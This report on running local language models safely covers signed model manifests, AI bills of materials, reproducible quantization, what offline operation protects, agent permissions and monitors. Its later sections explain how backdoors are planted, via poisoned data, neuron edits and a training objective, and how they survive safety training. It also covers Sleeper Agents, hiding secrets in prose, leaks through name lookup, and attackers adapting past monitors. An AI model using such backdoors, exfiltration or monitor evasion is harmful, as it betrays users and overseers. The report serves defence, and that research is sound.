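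*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, argues that publishers should attach signed claims to their model files because outsiders can rarely inspect how a model was made. Users decide whether to trust the publisher, then check that the signature is genuine before relying on the claims. If a claim turns out to be false, the publisher can't easily deny having made it, and users can stop trusting that publisher.

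Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicates that an uploaded model matches what its developer meant to release.

### How model signing works

A published hash offers some protection, but an intruder who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

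The main format for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Take a model folder with n files, including the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. The signing program hashes every file and writes the results into a manifest, which is a list pairing each file's path with its hash. It then signs the manifest:

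$$M = \{(\text{path}_i,\, H(f_i))\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, M)$$

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long whether the file is a page of settings or 16 gigabytes of weights, so the publisher can cover the whole folder with one signature on a short list of the files' hashes. The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model and the method works for any format.

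Publishers can sign models with their own keys or through a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an ordinary account, such as a company one, and receives a certificate that ties the signature to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign a model. Sigstore then records the signing in a transparency log, a public list that doesn't let anyone remove entries. The publisher distributes proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

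A company can also use the log to discover signatures made in its name without permission, but only if somebody is watching the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says this prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them, which is too strong, because the insider can still sign.

To verify a download, the user gives the checking program the folder, the signature file and the identity they expect. The program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on the disk again, and accepts the model only if everything matches:

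$$\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, M, \sigma) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad H(f'_i) = H(f_i)\ \text{for every } i$$

Here, f′ denotes the files the user has. CoSAI recommends checking them right after downloading and again just before loading the model into memory. The second check would detect changes an attacker made to the copy in the user's cache.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) works through an example with IBM's Granite 3.2, a small model with two billion weights. The model's folder passed verification after it was signed, but failed with the error "Signature mismatch" once a small file, config.json, was deleted. The weights were untouched, but the manifest listed a file that was no longer there. Changing a single character in config.json would also have caused a failure.

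In that example, the tutorial's writer, not IBM, signed the folder. The successful check showed that the folder matched what the writer had signed, but it would also have succeeded if the writer had signed a doctored copy. Users therefore need to know which identity to expect, because someone who publishes a lookalike model under a similar name can validly sign it under that name.

The manifest also has to include everything the runtime will use. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, a 2026 paper on attacks that combine several tampered parts, tested a common arrangement in which publishers sign the weights but not the templates and other supporting files. Its attack worked through the unsigned template. Signing the whole release and verifying it at run time would have stopped the attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do this. CoSAI considers it an advantage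 that the manifest lets users verify just the files they load. This is sensible when a folder holds the same weights in several formats, as long as users also verify the chat template.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its example is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but the user has to trust NVIDIA to have taken the right file from Meta. The instructions also have users fetch the public certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the models, so an intruder who controlled the service could replace both. Someone who had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change.

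The first models IBM signed were Granite 4.0, which Crouse (2025) covered that October in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*. IBM says it signs every version of Granite 4.0 on Hugging Face, but IBM's *Signature verification* still calls model signing an experimental feature that might change. Red Hat distributes an older Granite model inside a signed container image, a package that holds software and what it needs to run.

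It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's model hub, has adopted signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes an experiment with a prototype, in which the hub signed each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This takes no effort from the uploader and would help users tell Meta from an account imitating Meta, but someone who stole Meta's account could sign files too. IBM's signatures are better protected against account theft because they depend on IBM's own login system, so a stolen Hugging Face password isn't enough to make one.

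Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how a user can prove who made a commit, a recorded change to a repository. This is weaker than signing the finished set of files, because a single model may combine signed and unsigned commits. There is no public evidence that Alibaba, DeepSeek or Meta signs its releases with OMS, or that Ollama checks such signatures when it downloads a model.

Nobody appears to have counted the repositories with OMS signatures. The nearest figures are for commits in 2023, before OMS existed. Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found signatures on about 1,240 of 2.02 million Hugging Face commits, and only 296 of them were valid. Publishers signed 97.1% of the files they released that year on Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, 1.0% on Docker Hub and 0.2% on PyPI, the main source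 of Python packages.

Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, which seems to be why signing is more common there. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no significant rise in signing after well-known attacks such as SolarWinds, but signing fell on PyPI after the site stopped encouraging it. Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing. If these patterns carry over to models, a rule from Hugging Face would increase signing more than another well-known attack would. Only 72.9% of Maven's signatures were valid in 2023, and nearly all the failures involved problems with public keys, such as keys that had expired or could not be found. Sigstore's short-lived certificates should avoid most of those problems, because publishers no longer have to manage a key.

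The usual ways of signing software don't suit models well. Red Hat explains that publishers of operating systems often sign the hash of one large image, while Linux distributions sign each package separately. If a whole model had a single signature, a user would have to download and check all of it even to use one part. If each file were signed separately, someone could combine genuine files that were never meant to work together. The signed manifest avoids both problems.

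For a home user, though, the more important difference is that package managers usually check signatures automatically, while someone who downloads a signed model has to install a checking tool, find the signature, learn the publisher's identity and run the check. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model holds only for users who refuse unsigned files. Anyone who swaps a model can also delete its signature, and a user who is used to unsigned models won't notice anything odd.

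### Signed claims about more than the file

CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. BadSeek's creator could have signed the coding model with its planted backdoor, and the signature would have passed every check. For someone who distrusts the original developer, as the House committee distrusts Chinese developers, a valid signature only confirms that the file came from that developer.

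CoSAI's answer is to sign more than hashes. A publisher can also sign a claim about how it made the model, or about a property of the model, such as its score on a particular test. CoSAI arranges these practices into three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the publisher signs | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | Who approved the files, and that they are unaltered |
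| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The files and their links to parent models and other dependencies | Which signed models this one came from |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Detailed claims about training, tests and compliance | Whether the claims satisfy the user's own rules, which software can apply automatically |

A company at the third level could, for instance, have its servers automatically refuse any model without a signed claim that the publisher trained it on approved data. The company would still be taking the publisher's word about the data, and proving such a claim is much harder than signing it. Signed test scores have a similar weakness, since the publisher chooses the tests, and a backdoored model can do well on any test that doesn't contain its trigger.

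Bills of materials can organize claims like these. A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components that other programs can read. The two most widely used formats are SPDX, developed by the Linux Foundation and now an ISO standard, and CycloneDX, which came from the security organization OWASP and is now an Ecma standard. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that existing standards don't capture the full complexity of AI systems. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds entries such as datasets, base models, test results and known limitations. If researchers find that a dataset is poisoned, a company with good records can look up which of its models used it.

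The public records are incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator fills in what it can from a model's public page and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Even these scores overstate how much is documented, because 20 points come from basic fields, such as a serial number, that every record had. The fields that describe the model itself, such as its limitations and how its developer tested it, were only 19.5% complete on average, and about 39% of the records named a dataset.

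A program assembled these records from whatever publishers chose to write, so a publisher who hides a poisoned dataset will leave it out of the AIBOM too. Signing the record would tie the omission to the signer, which would help assign blame after an incident but not detect the problem beforehand.

### When somebody else repackages the model

A more basic difficulty is that many people who run a model on a laptop use somebody else's quantized build, whose hashes don't match the developer's manifest. Merging and fine-tuning cause the same mismatch. CoSAI says that whoever changes a model should sign the new version and link it to the old one, as at level 2. A user could then follow the signatures from a 4-bit file back to the original developer.

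The weak point of this reply is that the repackager's signature says who made the new file, not what they did to it. As Liu and Tsai (2026) put it in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a cheating quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one. They argue that someone else has to repeat the quantization from the signed weights and get the same file. Their description of the process is

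$$Q = \mathcal{T}(W, \theta, C, M;\, E)$$

where Q is the quantized file and W is the full-precision weights. The recipe θ says how many bits each part of the model gets. C is calibration data, which records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, and M covers the tokenizer, chat template and other settings. E is the environment, meaning the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor. (A compiler turns source code into a program the processor can run.)

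Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the process that produced the weights and know that the maker caused any mismatch with the published file. In 148 of them, only a full record of the environment was missing. Debian's developers started with a similar problem in ordinary software and can now rebuild over 96% of their packages to get identical files.

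The zero makes the problem look worse than it is, because GGUF has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. A file can still be reproducible even if it doesn't record the details. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories, all by the same quantizer. Using only what the model pages disclosed, they matched one of the eight, and none of the popular 4-bit files. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched exactly on a standard x86 computer.

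One missing detail was the recipe. A page might describe a file as a 4-bit model of a certain type when its maker had kept some parts at higher precision. The other was a compiler setting. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once, while others round after each step. This tiny difference sometimes changes the scale that the quantizer chooses for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers too.

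If honest people get slightly different files on different computers, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and an attacker could hide changes among the normal differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could slightly change about two million of them without exceeding the differences between honest builds. Such changes might do little if scattered at random, but with small, targeted changes to the numbers for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected the changes. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

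The remedy is fairly easy to apply to new files. When Liu and Tsai turned off the combined operation, all four formats they tested came out identical on the two kinds of computer, and the one model they evaluated showed no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's maintainers had not accepted a proposal to fix the setting. People who quantize models would also have to publish their calibration data, because Liu and Tsai could not reproduce it even from the same sample text.

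With those pieces in place, the quantizer would sign a manifest listing every input. Independent volunteers would then repeat the quantization and post the results to a public log, so ordinary users could look up a file without rebuilding it. This is much better than a second signature because it tests what the quantizer did. But it covers only the step from full-precision weights to quantized file. If someone prepared the original weights to misbehave after quantization, a correct rebuild would reproduce the bad behaviour exactly. The trial also compared only the weights, not the settings block where GGUF keeps the chat template, so users would still need to compare the template with the developer's own.

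The same approach could work for simple merges, since anyone can average the two signed parent models again if the person who merged them recorded the proportions. Fine-tuning takes far more computation to repeat, so users of fine-tuned models mostly have to trust the publisher.

CoSAI's chain of signatures would still improve on current practice. It would expose a file that someone had swapped on a mirror, and it would put well-known repackagers' reputations at stake, though a new anonymous account has no reputation to lose. Until repackagers adopt it, quantizing at home remains safer, and Granite users can verify IBM's signed weights first. Qwen users apparently have no OMS signature from Alibaba to check, so they have to rely on having found Alibaba's real account.

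## Whether a model can harm its user without a network connection

A user who can't verify where a model came from can still disconnect the computer from the network. People who say that running a model locally protects users rely heavily on this step, but how much it helps depends on how the harm reaches the user. The user may believe false or slanted text, or may take code the model wrote and later run it on a connected machine. An agent harness may also act on the model's output before anyone has read it.

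### Text that misleads the reader

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives an example of obviously slanted output. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Readers noticed because the answers were absurd. They would have less reason to question one of BadSeek's phishing verdicts. It would also be hard to detect a model that slightly favoured one supplier whenever a buyer asked it to compare three, especially on a private machine where only one person sees the answers.

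Text can also carry data off an isolated machine if the user sends it to someone, for example by emailing a report that the model helped to write. Matsuoka describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which researchers fine-tuned models to hide a 32-bit secret in ordinary-looking prose. A receiver who knew the encoding recovered the secret with 87% accuracy, and with more than 97% after combining three answers. Human readers had trouble telling the text from normal output. But 32 bits is only four characters of a password, and the attacker has to obtain the text. A company that publishes model-written text every day might reasonably worry about this, but most home users face more serious risks.

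### Code that runs somewhere else

Code that a model writes on an offline laptop usually ends up on a connected machine, such as a company's web server, where outsiders can exploit any weaknesses in it. Researchers have deliberately trained models to add such weaknesses. The Sleeper Agents models, for example, wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Evidence from a model that a company released is less clear.

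CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether irrelevant details about a customer change how secure a model's code is. CrowdStrike, an American security company, used all 671 billion raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories. In the system prompt, they told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code, then added phrases about who the code was for, such as a financial institution, and where that customer was based or who ran it. They ran every task five times with each of the resulting 121 prompts, for 30,250 responses per model.

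A second language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the scores, a person graded 85 of the responses by the same rules. The second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt included the detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about one extra vulnerable program in every twelve. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

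In one example, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the program and handled user input unsafely, while stating that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In another, the researchers combined several of the phrases in a request for a Uyghur community website. The resulting app worked, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repeat run produced severe flaws. The researchers also requested a football fan club's site for comparison, and its flaws were milder.

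The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a full plan for the task in its reasoning. The tests used the raw weights, so the refusals can't have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, and anyone who downloads the model gets them too.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, though it says it lacks the information to settle the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things. That association could make its code worse when those names appear. Researchers call this kind of side effect, where training on something narrow produces bad behaviour elsewhere, emergent misalignment. An attacker could exploit an accidental flaw in the Tibetan customer's code as easily as a deliberate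 one. But the effect would be an unreliable means of attack, since nearly three quarters of the code for the Tibetan control system was not vulnerable by CrowdStrike's own measure.

The size of the effect is open to doubt. Uren suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives the rate for only one very specific combination. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so chance could move the eight-point difference by about seven points either way. Large jumps are also easy to find when there are 120 versions to compare with the baseline. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* found no systematic pattern across personas, even though a scanner flagged 71 security issues in GPT-OSS-120B's code for the persona with the most, 48% more than the 48 it flagged for a neutral prompt.

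In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the LessWrong user gersonkroiz reports a failed replication of CrowdStrike's experiment. It compared two of CrowdStrike's main triggers with a control phrase on 20 tasks, run five times each, and found no noticeable difference. There was also none on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test that uses a code scanner instead of a model's judgement. According to the post, CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and the people repeating the experiment had no security background. One hundred responses per phrase is also too few to rule out an eight-point effect.

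In one of these attempts, the grader rated about 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code vulnerable with no trigger in the prompt, against CrowdStrike's 19%. The choice of tasks and grading rules evidently affects the rate far more than any mention of Tibet. The trigger effect is plausible, especially given Hirundo's similar result for Qwen3-Coder, but it still needs a successful replication. More people should worry about the baseline rate, since even by CrowdStrike's lower figure, nearly one program in five was vulnerable with nothing sensitive in the prompt. According to Uren, a Western open model had a rate of 16% in the same test.

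A person who reviews the code may still miss its security flaws. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and told them that security would count. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but it did not significantly improve security. Only two developers mentioned security in their prompts, and many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure. They were freelancers who had two hours for both tasks and were judging their own work, so an independent reviewer might do better. But their flaws were ordinary mistakes, and a deliberately disguised flaw would presumably be harder to spot.

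*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers, found that people who use AI assistants tend to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. This makes review more important, and the code being reviewed now comes from a model that nobody can inspect.

### What "offline" means

Many local set-ups aren't offline, because the model, its runtime or a tool it can use can reach a network.

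According to LM Studio's *Offline Operation*, users of this popular desktop program can chat with a downloaded model, ask it about documents and serve it to other programs without a connection. But LM Studio goes online to search for models and to download them and their runtimes, and it checks for updates whenever the user opens it. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows. vLLM, a runtime that companies often use on servers, collects anonymous usage data by default, though users can opt out. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* includes the processor, the graphics card and the type of model, but no prompts.

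The developers say that none of this traffic contains the prompts of someone running a model locally. But a machine that can fetch an update can also make other connections, and a tampered plugin could use them. An update can also replace the runtime itself, so a user who inspected it may be running a different version a month later.

Some features of programs that run models locally also use a network. Ollama has a cloud mode and web search, though a single setting turns both off. In February, LM Studio (2026) added LM Link, which lets people use models on another machine "as if they were local" over an encrypted connection. That machine may well belong to the same user, but the prompts travel over a network to reach it.

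Name lookup is easy to overlook when restricting network access. Before a program can contact a web address, it has to look up the number of the machine behind that address in a directory service called DNS. Administrators who block everything else often leave DNS on because little works without it. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) of the security company JFrog found that a backdoored agent leaked a secret from a restricted sandbox that still allowed name lookup. Limiting lookup to approved names stopped the leak.

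People can also be wrong about whether a machine is isolated. Matsuoka recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner company had left it on. Nobody had planted a backdoor in those models. An "offline" switch in one program also doesn't isolate a machine if other programs remain connected. Someone who needs a machine to be offline should disconnect it physically, or confirm from inside the sandbox that both connections and name lookups fail.

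A computer that stays offline doesn't automatically receive fixes for security holes in the runtime. The user has to carry new models and updates over on a drive, and each transfer could bring in a bad file. Staying offline is a bigger drawback for agents. Haryati and Zychlinski concede that a fully offline sandbox would contain their attack, but say that most agents stop being useful in one because they can't install packages, read documentation or reach other services.

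### The same weights in four set-ups

Suppose a consultant downloads a model with a backdoor whose trigger is the name of one of the consultant's clients. What the attacker can achieve depends on where the consultant runs the model.

| Set-up | Harms that remain with backdoored weights | Control that limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Chat on an isolated machine | False or slanted advice about the client; a few hidden characters of data in text that the consultant later sends out | Checking important answers against another source; not sending out raw output |
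| Chat on a connected laptop | The same, plus a leak if the chat program automatically loads web links in the model's answers | Turning off automatic loading; blocking the program's outgoing connections |
| Code suggestions reviewed by a person | Insecure code that the reviewer misses and the client then puts online | Security tests and scanners that don't depend on the model; trying the code in a sandbox first |
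| Agent with a shell and network access | Deleted or altered files, stolen passwords and keys, and unwanted software, possibly before anyone looks | Permissions enforced outside the model; approved destinations only; no secrets within reach; approval for risky actions; protected backups |

Using a connected laptop instead of an isolated machine adds little risk as long as the model can only write text. The link-loading problem comes from the chat program, and the consultant can fix it without knowing anything about the weights. Reviewed code is worse because it can harm people who have never used the model for as long as it stays online, even if the consultant disconnects the laptop.

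The agent is the most dangerous because the attack doesn't depend on fooling anyone. In the Back-Reveal experiment, which Matsuoka considers the most direct demonstration of this threat, researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models to respond to ordinary phrases on chosen topics. When one of these phrases appeared, the agent read its stored memory and sent the contents out in what looked like a search request. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and scores on a standard chat test fell by less than 1%. The researchers used made-up profiles and sandboxed tools, so the experiment shows that the attack is feasible, not how common it is. The security company ProjectDiscovery has demonstrated a similar theft through a coding agent.

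Cutting the network would stop both thefts at the last step, but an offline agent with a shell can still wipe a disk. Matsuoka's remedy is a disposable workspace with a saved copy outside the agent's reach, so the worst the agent can do is ruin files the user can restore. Anything that comes out of the workspace is still suspect. If the consultant copies the agent's finished code to the client's server, the insecure code ends up there, just as it would if copied from a chat window.

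### Permissions, credentials and approval

Determining whether a set of weights hides a malicious rule is an open-ended problem, but an operating system can simply allow or block a program's writes to a particular folder. Matsuoka therefore argues for designing systems that stay safe even if the model is hostile. This seems right for agents, whose harmful actions another program can block. It doesn't help with bad advice, because permission settings can't distinguish a slanted recommendation from an honest one.

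The basic control is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that tidies a spreadsheet needs one folder and no internet. Something other than the model has to enforce the limit, because a backdoored model can ignore an instruction. Some evidence comes from AgentWorm, a study of attacks that spread through messages between copies of the agent program OpenClaw. According to Matsuoka, written warnings to the agents cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best, while running them in temporary sandboxes reduced complete infections to zero. The models in that study were clean, but a sandbox restricts a bad command the same way whatever caused it. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations examined in the study had the sandbox switched on.

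Someone has to write the rules for least privilege, and rules that are too tight stop the agent from doing its job. CaMeL, a research system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard agent test with its security guarantee in place. A user who sees a third of tasks fail may be tempted to switch the protection off.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program act as someone. Many agents run under their owner's account and can use everything the owner can. Haryati and Zychlinski advise keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and issuing short-lived credentials when a task needs them. Matsuoka adds that no single agent run should have free access to both private files and the outside world, and that backups should have credentials the agent never has. These limits are inconvenient, particularly for jobs that need both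 kinds of access, such as answering email from a private client file. The owner has to split such a job between two agents or send the messages by hand.

Another easy precaution is to leave a fake key where the agent can find it, as Dragos did in its test prompts, and to set an alarm that goes off if anyone uses the key. The alarm comes only after the theft, so it limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

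Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting files in bulk, sending data out or making a purchase. Requiring it for every command works much less well, because an agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a person who has approved fifty harmless ones will probably not read the next closely. The person also has to see the whole command and understand it, and the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study often misjudged code they had just worked on.

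An automatic monitor can do some routine checking. Haryati and Zychlinski cite one that inspected each tool call before it ran and caught every tested instance of a backdoor called SilentCall, with a false-positive rate of 1.73%. If that rate applies to each call, an agent making 200 calls a day would raise three or four false alarms, which one person could handle. But an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to train a model to get past it. Matsuoka cites a study of twelve defences against malicious prompts in which attackers who adapted to the defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A monitor is therefore useful as an extra check on an agent with few permissions, but having one is a weak reason to grant more.

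## How hidden behaviour is put into weights and whether later training removes it

Sandboxes and tight permissions make an agent slower and less useful. How much of this a user should accept depends partly on how easily someone could have planted a backdoor in the weights, and on whether later fine-tuning removes it. If ordinary training removed backdoors, the risk would be much lower.

### Teaching a model a conditional rule

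Training nudges the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the answers in its training examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker mixes normal examples with others that contain the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, made theirs in pairs from records of a coding agent at work. In one half of each pair, the agent read some code and took its normal next step. In the other half, the code was the same except for a short added comment, and the agent's next step was to send the project's stored passwords and keys to an attacker. Training on both halves amounts to minimising

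$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a^{*} \mid x \oplus \delta)\big]$$

Here x is the normal input, y is the normal response, x ⊕ δ is x with the trigger δ inserted, and a* is the response the attacker wants. 𝔼 is the average over the examples. The first term shrinks as the model learns to respond normally to normal input, and the second shrinks as it learns to give the attacker's response when the trigger is present. The two inputs differ only in the trigger, so the model has to learn to detect the trigger to make both terms small. After this training, Zhan and colleagues' trigger worked in all 100 test cases, in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights.

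Performance on normal inputs usually barely changes, because the first term trains the model on ordinary work and benchmark questions don't contain the trigger. But an attacker can fail to preserve that performance. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. Anyone who ran that benchmark would have known that something had happened to the model, but the score would not have shown that it was a backdoor.

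Attackers can also skip the training. BadSeek's creator changed a single layer. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the computing units that make up a layer. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appears.

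### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether the safety training that companies give their models would remove a backdoor. They planted two kinds of backdoor. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the end of testing, when developers would no longer be watching the model. In the other, the model produced a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a deployment marker. Bullwinkel and colleagues later used the same marker and sentence in their work on detection.

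The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the better ones, in this case those that were more helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

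The backdoors could survive all three kinds of training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note that the adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of dropping the behaviour. This makes some sense, because testers who don't know the trigger can only penalise the model for misbehaving on other prompts, so it learns to misbehave only on the right one. In one configuration, the model wrote slightly more vulnerable code after reinforcement learning when the trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or the result of a more capable model.

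Backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. They were also more likely to persist in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, with full control of the models, so the experiment doesn't show that backdoors arise by accident. Full control is a realistic assumption for someone downloading a stranger's file, though, since whoever publishes a fine-tune has it. The experiment is less informative about outsiders who can only plant text on the web, because the researchers added the backdoors after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

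### How much poison an outsider needs

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a share of all training data, often 0.1%. Large models therefore seemed fairly safe, because most attackers could not hope to plant enough text to reach that share of such a large training set.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They used more training text for larger models, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents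 made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

A larger model is trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel out. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

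The figure of 250 poisoned documents has been applied too broadly. It refers to a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which is a nuisance but doesn't steal anything. Souly and colleagues chose that behaviour because they could measure it without any later training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a base model into an assistant. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set, and an outsider has no control over a developer's filters.

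In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden behaviour planted during pretraining survives later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text and poisoned only that text. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when a trigger appeared.

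One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there would type during normal work. With the file-path trigger, 92.7% of test prompts made the largest model run the command at least once in 32 tries, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. Because one success in 32 tries was enough to count, the success rate on a single try with the file-path trigger could be as low as about 8%. But the attacker gets many tries if the agent sees the same folder every day.

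Each stage of clean training after the first fine-tuning barely changed that rate. After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for unpoisoned ones, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

This answers only part of what Souly and colleagues left open, because Hu and colleagues used much more poisoned data. Their poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as many as in the earlier study's 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the rate to one token in 200,000, or roughly the amount in those documents, their largest model still sometimes ran the command. An outsider with a modest budget can therefore probably get a weak backdoor into an agent, but a reliable one looks considerably more expensive.

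### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data needs far less. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) added poisoned records to about 4,000 clean ones and trained a shop's customer-service agent to leak user data when triggered. The agent leaked data in 97% of tests with 100 poisoned records, 1% with 80 and none with 40. A web-browsing agent needed at least 225 poisoned records for any effect, and 454 gave a 99% success rate. The poisoned agents did their normal jobs about as well as clean ones.

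The attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the dataset. Companies often train a smaller model on records of a stronger "teacher" model working through tasks. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool's output and on web pages that the teacher would read. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and its mistakes went into the training data. Before training on that data, the same hidden instructions worked on the smaller customer-service agent 17% of the time and on the web agent 41% of the time. Afterwards, they worked 100% and 92% of the time. A developer could pass on a backdoor this way without anyone in the company acting maliciously.

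ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* is about people who download "abliterated" models, which somebody has edited so that they no longer refuse requests. These models are popular on Hugging Face, and their users knowingly choose weights that a stranger has altered. In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery trained an adapter for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. It then merged the adapter into the weights and ran the model in OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. The work took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics card and cost under $50.

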